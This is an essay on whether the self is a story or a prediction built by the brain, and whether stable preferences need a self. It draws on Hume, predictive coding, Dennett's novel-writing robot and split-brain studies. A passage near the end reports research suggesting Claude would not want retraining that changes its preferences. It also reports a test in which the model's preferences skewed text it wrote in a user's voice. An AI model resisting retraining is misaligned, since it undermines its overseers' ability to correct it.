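# The self as a story or prediction made by the brain, and whether a stable holder of preferences lies behind it

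## What it means to deny that there is a self

Most people take "I" to refer to something inside them that has their experiences, makes their decisions and stays the same from childhood to old age. Quite a few philosophers and neuroscientists think there is no such thing. Daniel Dennett's *The Self as a Center of Narrative Gravity* (1992) compares the self to a chair's center of gravity, which helps predict when the chair will tip over but is not part of it. Thomas Metzinger's *Empirical perspectives from the self-model theory of subjectivity* (2008) argues that only the experience of being a self exists, and that it comes from the brain's model of the organism it belongs to. Buddhist philosophers reached a related view much earlier, that a person is a convenient name for a stream of bodily and mental events. If any of these views is right, it is unclear what becomes of a person's preferences,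 since a preference seems to need somebody to hold it.

At noon, a man called Joe picks up the cream cake at the front of the cafeteria counter, and at three o'clock he tells a colleague that he really wanted the fruit. Everyone understands him, but his explanation assumes a lot. The want for fruit must have existed before he reached the counter. It must be Joe's, and not just his mood at three. It must outrank the want that led him to pick up the cake, or else "really" adds nothing. And there must be a self inside Joe that holds the want and is the same at noon and at three.

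Joe and his cake come from a dispute in economics. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, argue that many economists who study inconsistent choices unknowingly treat a person as a flawless reasoner trapped in a psychological shell. These economists try to recover the reasoner's wishes by subtracting the shell's mistakes. Suppose that Joe always takes whatever is at the front. If the staff put the fruit there tomorrow, he will take the fruit instead of the cake, so his choices leave open which he really wants.

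In this section, "the self" means what people take "I" to refer to, an owner of experiences and author of actions that lasts through time. "The person" means the whole human being whom others recognize, name and hold responsible, whether or not there is a self inside. Hardly anyone doubts that Joe, the man with the tray, exists as a person.

### What a consistent ranking requires

A unified preference-holder is a single subject with one consistent ranking of outcomes, which stays stable across contexts and explains the subject's choices. Decision theorists have exact terms for the consistency part, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) sets them out. Write A ≽ B for "this subject finds A at least as good as B". Four conditions then have to hold:

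- Completeness: for any two options, A ≽ B or B ≽ A (or both, if they tie).
- Transitivity: if A ≽ B and B ≽ C, then A ≽ C.
- Stability: the ranking stays the same whatever the hour, the wording of the question or the layout of the counter.
- Explanation: the subject takes the top-ranked option because it ranks at the top.

The explanation condition is stricter than it may seem, because it excludes one sense of "preference". Some economists use the word as shorthand for a pattern of choices, so "Joe preferred the cake" only repeats that he took it and doesn't explain why. Others think of preferences as states of mind that help to cause choices, or as whatever plays that role in the best theory of someone's behavior. A preference in either of these senses can explain a choice.

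A stamp collector's preferences are not transitive if she prefers stamp A to stamp B, B to C, and C to A. If she has A and will pay 10 cents for any swap she likes, a dealer can offer her C for A and 10 cents, then B for C and 10 cents, then A for B and 10 cents. After these three swaps she has the stamp she started with and 30 cents less, and the dealer can start again. This works only if she keeps paying however much she has already lost, so a collector who catches on can simply stop. She has no favorite among the three stamps, because for each one there is another she prefers, so her preferences can't be ranked from best to worst.

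She need not be foolish, either. The encyclopedia describes three boxes, each holding a red, a green and a blue Christmas ornament. The red ornament in box 1 is more attractive than the one in box 2, the green one in box 2 is more attractive than the one in box 3, and the blue one in box 3 is more attractive than the one in box 1. In each pair, the other two colors look equally attractive. It is therefore sensible to prefer box 1 to box 2, box 2 to box 3, and box 3 to box 1, even though these preferences form a circle.

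The collector may also be perfectly predictable. If she makes the same three swaps every Saturday for years, her preferences are stable, but they don't form a consistent ranking. So a person can have steady likes and dislikes without being a unified preference-holder.

Preferences can also be unstable. Infante and colleagues describe an experiment in which Daniel Kahneman, Jack Knetsch and Richard Thaler asked one group of students to choose between a coffee mug and various sums of money, and gave another group the mug first and asked at what price they would sell it back. Both groups could go home with either the mug or the money, but the median value was $3.12 for the choosers and $7.12 for the sellers. No student gave contradictory answers, since each answered only one version. But because the students were assigned at random, the wording is the obvious explanation for the difference,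 and it is hard to say which price is the mistake.

Infante and colleagues consider whether a better reasoner would know which he prefers. They imagine a Joe with unlimited information, attention, intelligence and self-control, but the same feelings. He knows everything the fruit would do for his health and how much he would enjoy the cake. If that does not settle which is better overall, more thinking will not settle it, and he makes no error in reasoning by taking whichever is at the front. This seems right for cake and fruit, but not for every choice. The same economists accept that people who buy identical energy on a more expensive tariff have made a mistake, because they want to pay less. Some choices may therefore have a real preference behind them, while others may not.

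### Hume's bundle of perceptions

Doubts about whether there is a self that has wants usually start from a report by the Scottish philosopher David Hume. Some philosophers of his day held that everyone is directly aware, at every moment, of a simple and unchanging self. In *Of personal identity*, a section of his *Treatise of Human Nature* (1739), Hume replied that he had looked for such a self and found only particular perceptions, such as a feeling of cold, a pain or a moment of hatred. "I never can catch myself at any time without a perception," he wrote.

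Hume also argued from his theory that every genuine idea derives from some impression, roughly a sensation or a feeling. The idea of a self that lasts a lifetime would need an impression that lasts a lifetime, and there is none, because sensations and passions come and go. He concluded that nobody has such an idea, even if they think they do. In his view, a mind is a bundle of perceptions in rapid succession, and philosophers still call this the bundle view.

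Hume attributed the belief in a lasting self to a habit of the imagination. People call a ship the same ship after carpenters have replaced much of it, and a church the same church after the brick building has collapsed and the parish has rebuilt it in stone, because the mind passes so easily from the old one to the new. It passes just as easily between its own perceptions, because memories resemble the experiences they copy and one thought causes the next. Hume compared the mind to a republic, which persists while its members and even its laws change. He added that a person can likewise change in character and disposition without becoming someone else, so on his account the same person may come to want different things.

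Introspection alone cannot rule out a self, because Hume would have found exactly the same things if the self were a subject that could never become an object of its own attention. Hume also grew unhappy with his own account of what holds the bundle of perceptions together. In the *Appendix* to the *Treatise*, he admitted to being lost in a "labyrinth". He had treated each perception as a separate thing that could exist on its own, and he held that the mind never perceives a real connection between separate things. He could find no theory that satisfied him of how perceptions are then united in one consciousness. This leaves the unity of a mind unexplained, though it does not show that there is an inner self.

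### Hidden causes and prediction errors

Some neuroscientists now explain belief in a self differently. They think the brain infers a self much as it infers everything else. Millidge, Seth and Buckley (2021), in *Predictive Coding*, trace the idea to the nineteenth-century physicist and physiologist Hermann von Helmholtz. He considered why a scene seems to stay still when people move their eyes but seems to move when they press on an eyeball with a finger. Helmholtz concluded that the brain uses its own commands to the eyes to predict how the image will shift, then cancels that shift. The brain doesn't predict the shift caused by the finger in this way, so the scene seems to move.

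*A tutorial on the free-energy framework for modelling perception and learning* (Bogacz, 2017) works through a very simple case. An animal with a single light receptor needs to know the diameter of a piece of food, but it senses only brightness. The diameter is a latent variable, a quantity that the animal cannot observe but infers because it explains what the animal does observe.

To make the inference, the animal needs a generative model, which predicts observations from assumed hidden causes. Bogacz's model has two parts. The first, p(v), is the animal's expectation before looking that food is usually about 3 units across, with a variance of 1. The second, p(u | v), describes how size produces light. An item of diameter v gives a brightness u that is v² on average, with noise of variance 1. Multiplying the two gives the whole model, p(u, v) = p(u | v) × p(v). Perception has to use this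 model in reverse, to infer the size from the brightness.

Suppose a brightness of 2 arrives. Food of the usual size should have given 9. The difference between the signal and the prediction, here −7, is the prediction error, and it pushes the estimate of the diameter down. As the estimate drops, another error grows, the gap between the estimate and the usual size, and pulls it back up. The estimate φ comes to rest where the two cancel:

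(3 − φ)/Σp + 2φ(2 − φ²)/Σu = 0

Σp is the variance of the expectation and Σu is the variance of the light signal. The factor 2φ appears because brightness changes faster with size when the item is large. With both variances at 1, the answer is about 1.6. The light alone would give 1.4, the square root of 2, and past experience alone would give 3.

Dividing each error by its variance gives the error its weight. The inverse of the variance is the precision, which is the reliability the animal assigns to a signal or an expectation. If the animal has a worse receptor, with a noise variance of 10 and so a precision of 0.1, the same equation yields about 2.1, because the animal now relies more on what it already believed.

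According to predictive coding, the theory that Millidge and colleagues review, the cortex does this in many layers, each of which predicts the activity of the layer below and receives the errors from it. The theory began as a narrow account of certain responses in the retina and visual cortex and now covers learning, movement and psychiatric disorders. *Ontology-constrained multi-LLM scoring of hypothesis support in the predictive processing literature* warns that researchers no longer agree on what counts as rigorous evidence for it.

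The proposal is that "I", like the diameter, is a hidden cause in the brain's model, one that ties together signals such as the sight of a hand and the feeling of a touch on it. The animal's estimate of 1.6 is also a construction, but the piece of food still has a real diameter. Calling the self an inference explains where the belief in it comes from, but leaves open whether anything corresponds to that belief. It also leaves open whether other good models of the same data would contain the same variable, which would make it a "natural latent".

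### Three different denials

Someone who says "there is no self" could mean any of these:

1. There is no inner thing that is the self.
2. The self that people experience is a representation the brain builds.
3. There is no stable set of preferences belonging to the person.

Hume argued for the first claim, and his account of the imagination is a precursor of the second. In *Divided Minds and the Nature of Persons*, the British philosopher Derek Parfit defends a view close to the first claim, that persons exist but not as anything separate from brains, bodies and mental events. None of this concerns preferences. The cases ahead include an imaginary robot, patients who have lost their memories and volunteers who feel that a rubber hand is theirs. Each needs checking against all three claims, because evidence for one may have no bearing on another.

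Denying that people have an inner self does not imply that they lack stable preferences. That inference needs the extra premise that only an inner self can hold a preference, and committees are a counterexample. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy allows that the agent with a preference may be a collective, and nobody thinks a hiring committee has a self inside it. One committee may rank three candidates the same way regardless of the order in which it reads their files. Another, deciding by majority vote, may have no ranking because it prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, even though each member's own ranking is consistent.

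The dispute about Joe's lunch has produced a similar result. *The econ within or the econ above* defends the idea of corrected preferences by defining them as the ones a person would have if her attitudes were consistent with one another. This definition doesn't require a flawless reasoner inside her. Neither the definition nor an argument against the inner reasoner shows whether real people come close to having such preferences.

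The claim that the brain builds the experienced self also doesn't show that a person lacks stable preferences. Bogacz's animal could construct a new estimate for every item it meets and still choose the larger one every time. If Joe's brain constructs his feeling of being someone, his appetites and habits may still be steady, or they may shift with the layout of the counter. The claim does imply that Joe could be wrong about what he wants, because he would be consulting a model of himself that could contain errors. That is a reason to compare what people say about their preferences with what they do.

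The reverse inference fails as well. An immortal soul could change its mind every morning.

A weaker connection probably explains why people treat the claims as one. Joe's "what I really want" sounded safe because the want seemed to belong to someone inside him. If there is no such someone, nothing guarantees that the want was there all along. To find out, one would have to offer him cake and fruit on different days, in different positions on the counter, and see which he takes.

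## Dennett's novel-writing robot

Suppose somebody offers Joe cake and fruit every day for a month, and his choices show no clear pattern. Dennett's essay on the self suggests that Joe may have had no preference until he said which he preferred, rather than a real preference that was hard to detect. Dennett says little about preferences. He argues from examples about furniture, detective stories and a robot, and what his argument implies for Joe depends on its steps.

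### Centers of gravity and Sherlock Holmes

A center of gravity has a location but no mass, color or other physical property. Yet people use it in explanations that sound causal. If someone asks why a lamp doesn't tip over, "because its center of gravity is so low" is as good a reply as "because it's nailed to the table". Pouring water out of a pitcher moves the pitcher's center of gravity. Sticking bubble gum on the handle makes the center jump to a new place without passing through the points in between, which no physical object could do.

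Dennett also imagines a steam-powered unicycle whose center of gravity happens to follow exactly the path of one iron atom in the crankshaft. It would still be a mistake to call that atom the center of gravity. He thinks anyone who hopes to find the self in a particular part of the brain is making the same mistake.

Dennett borrows a distinction from the philosopher Hans Reichenbach, who called things that scientists infer but can't see, such as atoms and neutrinos, illata, and purely abstract objects abstracta. One way to tell them apart is to check whether every question about the thing has an answer. Any question about a real thing does, even if nobody can find it. Aristotle either had a mole on his left shoulder blade or didn't, though nobody will ever know which. But there is no answer to whether Sherlock Holmes had one, because nothing in Conan Doyle's stories settles it. Some details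 that Conan Doyle left out are still settled. Holmes did not have three nostrils, because readers may assume that his nose was normal unless the text suggests otherwise.

When the animal guesses the size of its food from the light, the food is an inferred entity in Reichenbach's sense. It has a definite diameter, so the animal's guess may be wrong. If the self is an abstract object, as Dennett believes, then some questions about it have no right or wrong answer.

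### "Call me Gilbert"

An obvious objection is that it takes a real self to invent a fictional one, so selves can't all be fictional. Holmes needed Conan Doyle, and Ishmael, who narrates *Moby-Dick*, needed Herman Melville.

Dennett replies with a thought experiment about a computer that writes novels. Its engineers stocked it with information but didn't plan any particular story, and Dennett stipulates that it is not conscious. When switched on, it prints "Call me Gilbert", followed by what reads like Gilbert's autobiography. Readers can interpret the book as they would any other and work out what Gilbert is like. Gilbert is a fictional self, and on Dennett's stipulation no self created him.

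Next, Dennett puts the computer on wheels and gives it a television camera. Now the story matches what happens to the machine. If you hit the robot with a baseball bat, Gilbert's story soon includes somebody who looks like you doing the same to him. When the robot gets stuck in a closet, it calls "Help me!", and if you let it out, it sends a note: "Thank you. Love, Gilbert." Gilbert is still a character in a story, but the story is a useful guide for anyone who has to deal with the robot.

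Dennett thinks people are in much the same position. In his view, a human brain knows no more about what it is doing than the robot's computer does, and it produces a stream of talk about someone called "I". Listeners, including the speaker, make sense of what the body says and does by positing a single character at the center of the story. For Dennett, this character is the self, which he calls a "center of narrative gravity".

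Stipulating a dumb machine that writes a passable novel doesn't show that one is possible. Velleman (2020), in *Self to Self*, notes that such a machine may sound like a blind man who sees, but he accepts the stipulation for the sake of argument. If the machine is at least conceivable, the objection about Melville is much weaker, because it relied on the feeling that a character makes no sense without a real self behind it.

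### Rabbit Angstrom's youth

Conan Doyle is no longer alive to answer questions about the mole, but John Updike was alive when Dennett wrote, and had published three novels about a former basketball star called Rabbit Angstrom. Dennett imagines readers sending Updike a list of questions about Rabbit's youth and asking for another novel to answer them. Updike would have to make up the answers, rather than reveal secrets he had kept back or do research as a biographer would, and Rabbit would then have a more definite youth than before. Dennett thinks that people treat one another like this all the time, asking questions whose answers fill in the character.

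Some questions about what Joe wants have an answer before anyone asks. He would rather eat cake than gravel, and everything he has ever done supports this, just as everything in the Holmes stories supports Holmes having two nostrils. But whether he prefers cake or fruit may be more like whether Holmes has a mole, which the stories don't settle. Joe's past lunches, habits and feelings may fit either answer equally well. If so, when he tells his colleague at three o'clock that he really wanted the fruit, he is adding to his story, rather than reporting or lying about a want he had at noon. If he then starts buying apples and feels he has let himself down whenever he takes the cake, "Joe prefers fruit" has become true.

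Joe would have had no earlier preference to discover by looking harder, so this goes further than saying that people often don't know what they want. He would also have had no earlier preference to change, so it differs from saying that people change their minds. The students who put such different values on the same coffee mug may be another example, since perhaps many of them had no price for a mug until they had to write one on a form.

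If asking people what they prefer creates the preference, the wording of the question should easily sway their first answer, and their later choices should follow that answer, whatever it was. A preference that existed beforehand should resist the wording from the start. Repeating the first answer wouldn't be enough to show that asking had created a preference, since people may only want to look consistent. They would also have to choose in line with that answer when doing so means giving something up and nobody is reminding them of what they said.

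The comparison with Rabbit is limited because Joe has a body that affects what he likes. Updike could invent any youth for Rabbit, even one that contradicted the earlier books, but Joe can't make fruit taste good to him by saying that it does.

Dennett also asks what would happen if Updike forgot the first novel and put Rabbit in two places at once. No fact would settle where Rabbit really was. Readers who dislike the contradiction could treat Rabbit as two characters, and Dennett thinks people sometimes do the same with a human being. He discusses Sybil, a woman whose published case history described many personalities, a condition then called multiple personality disorder and now called dissociative identity disorder. Some psychotherapists told him that Sybil was in effect a novel-writing machine that had met a very eager reader, and that her therapist's questions had prompted the new characters.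 Dennett accepts this explanation for the many characters that tend to appear once therapy begins, but he thinks that in some cases two, three or four were there before it.

Dennett calls the published case histories only "putatively true", so they are weak evidence, but they help clarify his view. For him, saying that a body has two selves means that its words and deeds make much better sense as two stories than as one. The same could be said of preferences. If everything a woman says and does fits one preference ranking at the office and another at home, an interpreter may understand her better as two preference-holders than as one.

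### Whether the story steers the robot

Baker (2016), in *Making sense of ourselves*, objects that Dennett uses "us" ambiguously, sometimes for real human beings and sometimes for selves, which he considers fictional characters. Dennett's claim that we are all novelists must be about human beings, Baker argues, since fictional characters don't write anything. Against Marya Schechtman, another narrative theorist, Baker adds that a person must already exist before she can tell a story about herself.

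In *Artifactual selves*, Dennett (2016) replies that Baker has overlooked a kind of fiction that theorists use, such as the Equator. The Equator is an abstraction, and a sailor who called it an illusion would have misunderstood it. Dollars, poems and software also aren't made of any material, though they depend on material things to carry them.

This is a good answer to anyone who thinks that a center of narrative gravity must be an illusion, but it doesn't answer Baker's point about authorship. Somebody or something has to tell the story, and in the thought experiment the robot exists before Gilbert does. Dennett can accept this by saying that the person tells the story and the self is the character in it, but then the person is not a fiction.

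Velleman agrees with most of Dennett's account but denies that the character is unreal. "We invent ourselves," he writes, "but we really are the characters whom we invent." He uses "fictive" for something made up that may still be true. Someone who thinks of himself as shy, or as interested in jazz, may become so partly because he thinks it. Similarly, if the robot prints "Gilbert went to look for the dog" and then goes to look for the dog because it printed this, the sentence is made up but also true.

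Velleman also finds a gap in Dennett and the psychologist Nicholas Humphrey's account of multiple personality. They suggested that different systems in the brain take turns producing the patient's speech, which leads listeners to posit different selves. But according to the reports, patients who switch personality also change their posture, gait, handwriting and projects. The account doesn't explain why these should change along with the speech if the brain is only a collection of systems that each work independently.

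Ismael (2006), in *Saving the Baby*, describes a mechanism by which they might. Her example is a ship that steers by a map. The crew take sightings and instrument readings, which are used to calculate the ship's position. A computer marks the position on the map, checks it against the destination, compares routes and issues an order, such as to head due north. The crew carry out the order and take new readings, and the cycle repeats. The crew could all be automatons that understand nothing, and the ship would need no captain. Yet information from every part of the ship comes together on the map and guides its course.

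Dennett likes to compare the brain to a termite colony, which builds elaborate mounds and sends out raiding parties even though no termite has a plan of the mound and there is no central map. Ismael argues that he has described something odder, a ship that keeps a map, plots its position, and goes through all the stages of deciding on a course, then issues an order that has no effect while other machinery turns the rudder. She doubts that evolution would have produced so much equipment if it did nothing.

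She acknowledges that Dennett gives the inner story a larger role in other writings, and the essay about Gilbert shows some sign of this too. In it, Dennett adapts an idea from the psychologist Julian Jaynes to speculate about how people began to talk to themselves. Early humans who got stuck on a problem would ask for help aloud. One day somebody asked when nobody else was around, heard the question, and came up with an answer. Hearing the question let one part of the brain get help from another to which it was poorly connected. Dennett also draws on Michael Gazzaniga's studies of patients whose brain hemispheres had been surgically disconnected. If anything like this is right, talking to oneself carries information that the rest of the brain uses.

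An engineer could easily check whether the robot's story affects its behavior by cutting the connection between the story and the wheels. Nobody can test a human being so neatly, and whether a person's story affects what they do probably varies from one action to another. Ismael expects simpler systems to handle most behavior, and compares the inner story to the chief executive of a large bureaucracy that mostly runs itself.

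Her account also improves on the comparison between Joe and Updike. When the spokesperson for a supreme court announces its ruling, the announcement makes the decision. Before that, there are only the opinions of the separate justices. Ismael thinks that a person's "I" works in a similar way, by giving one voice to many separate processes. Joe's "I want fruit" could therefore be true because he has said it. But a ruling matters only if people enforce it, and Joe's statement likewise has little effect if he keeps reaching for the cake.

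### People who don't live in a story

All of this assumes that people tell themselves the story of their lives. The British philosopher Galen Strawson, in *Against Narrativity*, denies that everyone does this, and names Dennett among those who think everyone does. He also rejects the common view that people need such a story to live well.

Strawson calls people "Diachronic" if they naturally think of their present self as something that existed in the distant past and will exist in the distant future. "Episodic" people don't, although they know they are the same human being throughout. Strawson counts himself as Episodic. He remembers falling out of a boat, and the memory is from the point of view of someone falling, but he has no sense that the self now remembering it was the one that fell. Being Episodic does not come from having a bad memory. One of his examples is Updike, who had a powerful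 memory but wrote of a persistent feeling that he was just beginning.

Strawson's evidence is his own experience and his impressions of his friends and various writers, so it can't show how common Episodic people are. Lukić (2024) thinks such people are very rare, and that they limit the narrative view without providing an alternative. But even one would refute the claim that all normal people experience their lives as stories.

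Strawson's case is a weaker objection to the idea of the self as a center of gravity than to the idea of the self as a story. A chair has a center of gravity without having a story, and Strawson's friends can predict what he will do by thinking of him as a single character with certain tastes and opinions. If he has liked the same wine for thirty years, he has a stable preference, even if he feels no connection with the man who first ordered it. His case suggests that a person can have a steady character without a story.

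### Averaging out a person's wants

Sebo, in *The Self as a Center of Psychological Gravity*, distinguishes a center of gravity from the hero of a story. A person can't raise his center of gravity by sincerely believing that his head weighs 100 pounds. But if the self is the hero of a person's own story, it changes whenever the story does, even if the story is wrong. Sebo borrows a case from Schechtman in which a man, Tim, has suppressed all memory of being mean to his siblings and sincerely thinks of himself as a loving brother. Tim's hostility, which his story leaves out, explains why he punched his brother. The fact that the story's hero is a loving brother can't explain it.

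So Sebo proposes that the self is whatever people are trying to describe when they tell such stories. He thinks this is a simple set of beliefs, desires and traits at the middle of a person's actual, shifting ones. Suppose you believe in God with a confidence of 0.6 around religious friends and 0.4 around atheists, and spend half your time with each. Your center of psychological gravity includes belief in God with a confidence of 0.5. Suppose you also value work slightly above family among colleagues, and family slightly above work at home. At your center, the two have equal value. Sebo suggests that if you have to choose between a promotion with longer hours, a demotion with shorter ones and your current job, you should probably keep your current job.

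The average gives people something like a consistent ranking, and it doesn't depend on what they believe about themselves. But as Sebo admits, it can favor keeping your job even if you never prefer that, because you would rather have the promotion when you are at the office and the demotion when you are at home. The average is never off by more than 0.1 about your belief in God, but it is wrong about the job in both places because a small shift in what you value is enough to change which option you prefer. Sebo defends the average as simple and accurate enough for most practical purposes. That seems fair when a person's wants vary only a little and the choice isn't close. When the choice is close, someone predicting which form you will sign should find out where you will be at the time.

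Another option is to look for stability in how a person responds to each situation. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026), a paper about training language models, defines a persona along these lines. Someone who writes formally at work and casually to friends can still have a single persona, if the persona and the situation together predict the writing. By this standard, a woman who reliably puts work first at the office and family first at home has a stable character. But her ranking of work and family changes with context, so she is not a unified preference-holder.

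### When an abstraction is real

Both Dennett and Sebo rely on the idea that an abstraction deserves to be taken seriously if it predicts well. Dennett defends this idea in *Real Patterns* (1991), where he invents his "lost sock center", the center of the smallest sphere that would enclose every sock he has ever lost. It is as abstract and well defined as a center of gravity, but useless for prediction.

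Dennett's main example of a useful abstraction comes from the Game of Life, which the mathematician John Conway invented. It takes place on a grid of squares, each either on or off. At every step, a square with exactly two neighbors that are on stays as it is, a square with exactly three turns on or stays on, and any other square turns off or stays off. Certain groups of five squares that are on, called gliders, reappear in the same shape every four steps, one square further along a diagonal, although the squares themselves don't move. One can predict a glider's path by applying the rule to every square, or by treating the glider as a moving object and working out that it will reach the corner in, say, forty steps. The second method takes much less work, but it fails if the glider runs into something on the way.

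Dennett counts a pattern as real if it allows a more efficient description of the data than a list of every detail, whether or not anyone has noticed the pattern. The description may have exceptions. Two observers can therefore find different patterns in the same behavior, perhaps a simple one with many exceptions and a complicated one with few, and Dennett thinks there may be no further fact about which observer is right.

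In this sense Joe can really prefer cake without a self inside him that prefers it, as long as the preference predicts what he eats for lunch better than the layout of the counter does.

### Gilbert's successors

Machines can now write passable novels. Language models learn to predict how a text continues, and because so much text is by or about people, they learn to write in the voices of many characters. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), of Anthropic, suggest in *The Persona Selection Model* that the company's AI assistant, Claude, is best understood as one of these characters, and the underlying model as something like its author. Further training makes the character more helpful and knowledgeable, but it remains a character. The paper compares it to Hamlet, whose psychology people can sensibly discuss even though he isn't real.

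This supports Dennett's claim that a machine can produce a character coherent enough that we can use it to predict the machine's own behavior. Marks and colleagues argue, for instance, that because Claude prefers not to answer harmful requests, we can predict that it won't want retraining that would make it comply. None of this confirms that a character can arise without any real selves. Dennett could stipulate that his machine was not conscious, but Marks and colleagues think it plausible, though highly uncertain, that AI systems have conscious experiences. The models also learned from human writing, so a critic can still say that real selves were needed to create the fictional one.

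It is also unclear whether the preferences belong only to the character. Marks and colleagues gave an earlier model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, an unfinished message in which a human user was about to flip a coin. Heads meant Claude would get a probability problem, a kind of task it likes, and tails meant it would have to help poison a city's water supply. Although the model was writing the user's words, not Claude's, it continued with "heads" 88 percent of the time and "tails" 1 percent. Before its further training, the same model typically gave the two outcomes about even odds across many versions of the test. Perhaps the character's traits affect whatever the model writes, or the author has come to share the character's preferences.

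## Split-brain patients and choice blindness

Gilbert's readers could check his story against what happened to the robot, but Joe's colleague can't check Joe's, because nobody recorded what Joe wanted at noon. An experimenter has to know the real cause of a choice to catch someone explaining it wrongly, and the surest way to know the cause is to arrange it. Researchers have done this with people whose brain hemispheres had been surgically disconnected, by showing each hemisphere a different picture, and with ordinary volunteers, by using a card trick. Some people in both groups calmly explained choices they had not made, or gave reasons that could not have been the real ones.

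Psychologists call this confabulation, which means giving a false account of one's own past, actions or reasons while believing it to be true.

### A chicken claw and a snow shovel

The corpus callosum is the largest bundle of nerve fibers connecting the two hemispheres of the brain. Surgeons sometimes cut it in people with severe epilepsy to keep seizures from spreading between the hemispheres. These split-brain patients seem surprisingly normal once they have recovered. *A little history goes a long way* describes how this puzzled the researcher Roger Sperry, who began experimenting on cats and monkeys to find out what the corpus callosum was for. Michael Gazzaniga, who worked with Sperry, went on to study human patients for decades.

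The experiments rely on each hemisphere receiving visual input from the opposite side of the point a person is looking at. Each hemisphere also mainly controls the opposite hand, and in most people the left hemisphere produces speech. When a split-brain patient stares at a dot and a picture flashes to its left, too briefly for the eyes to move, the picture reaches the right hemisphere but can't cross the corpus callosum to the left one.

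In his best-known trial, Gazzaniga showed a patient a chicken claw on the right and a snow scene on the left. The patient then looked at a set of cards, visible to both hemispheres, and pointed with each hand to the card that best matched what he had been shown. His right hand pointed to a chicken, to go with the claw, and his left to a shovel, to go with the snow. Gazzaniga asked why the left hand was pointing to the shovel. The left hemisphere, which had to produce the answer, had received only the claw. Weber State University's *An Experiment with a Split-Brain Subject* notes that the patient answered immediately. The claw went with the chicken, he explained, and "you need a shovel to clean out the chicken shed".

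A better answer would have been "I don't know." Gazzaniga, in a short account published by The Planetary Society, attributes the reply to an "interpreter" in the left hemisphere that constantly produces explanations for what the person does. The interpreter has no special access to the causes of an action, so it relies on whatever information reaches it, much as a bystander would. Gazzaniga also uses it to explain why split-brain patients still feel like one person.

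Bekir, Hopf and colleagues (2025) describe a newer example in *No disconnection syndrome after near-complete callosotomy*. They asked a woman they call TJ to copy patterns with colored blocks. With her right hand she couldn't even arrange the blocks in a square, and she said there was something wrong with her vision. With her left hand, she then copied most of the patterns quickly and accurately, which suggests her vision wasn't the problem. She made only two attempts with her right hand, so this is an anecdote, but it closely resembles the shovel trial.

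Both patients gave a wrong explanation, but the man's choice of card was a good one, since a shovel goes with snow. The trial shows that someone can act for one reason and sincerely give another, which is some support for the claim that the brain builds the self people experience. The patient believed that he had made the choice and that he knew why, but his explanation was a guess. The trial is not evidence that he lacked stable preferences.

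This patient's mistake is also weak evidence about people whose hemispheres are connected. With an intact brain, the patient's left hemisphere would have received the information about the snow, and the patient would presumably have said that the shovel was for the snow. The interpreter may guess quite well when it isn't missing half the evidence.

### Whether a split brain holds two minds

Outside the laboratory, split-brain patients show little sign of being two people, although Gazzaniga's description of a "talking" brain explaining what a "silent" brain has done makes it sound as if they are. *Split-Brain* (de Haan, Corballis and colleagues, 2020), a review by researchers from different sides of this dispute, notes that patients report feeling unchanged after the operation. Their families also seem to deal with only one person.

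Some laboratory evidence also conflicts with the textbook account, which predicts that only the left hand can respond correctly to a picture on the left. De Haan and colleagues recount a 2017 report by Yair Pinto and his colleagues on a patient who did not fit this prediction. When a picture appeared on the left, the patient was better at matching it to another picture, and when it appeared on the right, the patient was much better at matching it to a word. In both cases, it made no difference whether the patient answered aloud, with the left hand or with the right hand.

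Patients can also report a flash of light and its location anywhere in their field of view, using either hand or speech. De Haan and colleagues suggest that patients who told earlier experimenters they had seen "nothing" on the left may have meant that they couldn't identify or name what they saw. But most patients can't tell whether a shape on the left matches one on the right. Perception therefore seems largely divided, while the control of responses seems more unified.

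The unified responses have several possible explanations. Surgeons leave deeper connections between the hemispheres intact, and these may carry some information across. Each hemisphere also has some control over the arm on its own side. Gazzaniga and his colleagues emphasize a third possibility, which they call cross-cueing. When the right hemisphere receives a picture, the eyes or face may move slightly, and the left hemisphere can use that movement as a clue. Most patients had years to learn to use such cues before researchers tested them.

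In one of Gazzaniga's favorite anecdotes, reported in Discover's *the last of the split brain patients*, he flashed the word "smile" to a patient's right hemisphere and "face" to the left, and the patient's right hand drew a smiling face. The left hemisphere, which mainly controls that hand, had received only "face", so information about the smile must have reached it somehow. Bekir and colleagues describe the opposite result with "hot" on the left and "dog" on the right. Patients say they saw "dog" and draw a fire with the left hand, but never combine the two words into a hot dog.

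Even a complete account of how information crosses between the hemispheres might not settle how many minds there are. Two minds that had learned to coordinate would look like one from the outside, and so would a single mind whose experiences no longer fitted together, which de Haan and colleagues compare to watching a film with the sound out of sync. They conclude that the evidence is insufficient, and they take seriously the philosophers' suggestion that the number of minds may not be a whole number. *Visual integration across fixation* (2023) reports that a patient could deliberately, but not automatically, combine what was on the left and right, and concludes that the conscious mind remains unified. *Hemispheric disparity theory* (2026) argues that the unity is only apparent.

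Bekir and colleagues think their results count against Pinto. They tested three patients with a completely severed corpus callosum, including TJ. When they touched a finger on one of TJ's hands, she could indicate the spot on the same hand 26 times out of 26, but she found the matching spot on the other hand only 4 times out of 30, no better than guessing. The other two patients had the same difficulty. This is good evidence that information about touch wasn't crossing between the hemispheres, but it doesn't fully answer Pinto, whose main result was about pictures. Bekir and colleagues didn't ask their patients to respond to a picture on one side with each hand in turn.

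The surgeon of their fourth patient, BT, had left about a centimeter of the corpus callosum at the back, a part that researchers associate with vision. Bekir and colleagues expected BT to combine visual information from both sides but to fail with touch and language, yet he passed every test. He matched touches between his hands 10 times out of 10 and named four of the five objects placed in his left hand. The deeper connections were intact in all four patients, so they alone can't explain why BT did so much better than the others.

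Earlier patients with a similar remnant did show some deficits, but researchers tested several of them within months of surgery and first tested BT almost six years after his. His brain may have needed time to reorganize around the surviving fibers, or he may have had more of them. Either way, a centimeter-long strip of tissue was enough for him to act as one person. This fits Ismael's picture of a ship that steers by a map and needs no captain.

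All these conclusions rest on very few people. According to Discover, much of the research comes from about a dozen patients, all getting older, and surgeons now rarely perform the full operation. Some of the new tests were also very short. One of Bekir's patients with a complete cut named three of five objects in his left hand, but the study's threshold for doing better than chance was four.

The dispute matters most to the claim that there is no inner self. If cutting some fibers turned one conscious subject into two, it would be hard to believe that the self is a simple thing that can't be divided. But nobody has shown that this happens, and even if it does, there could still be a self made of parts.

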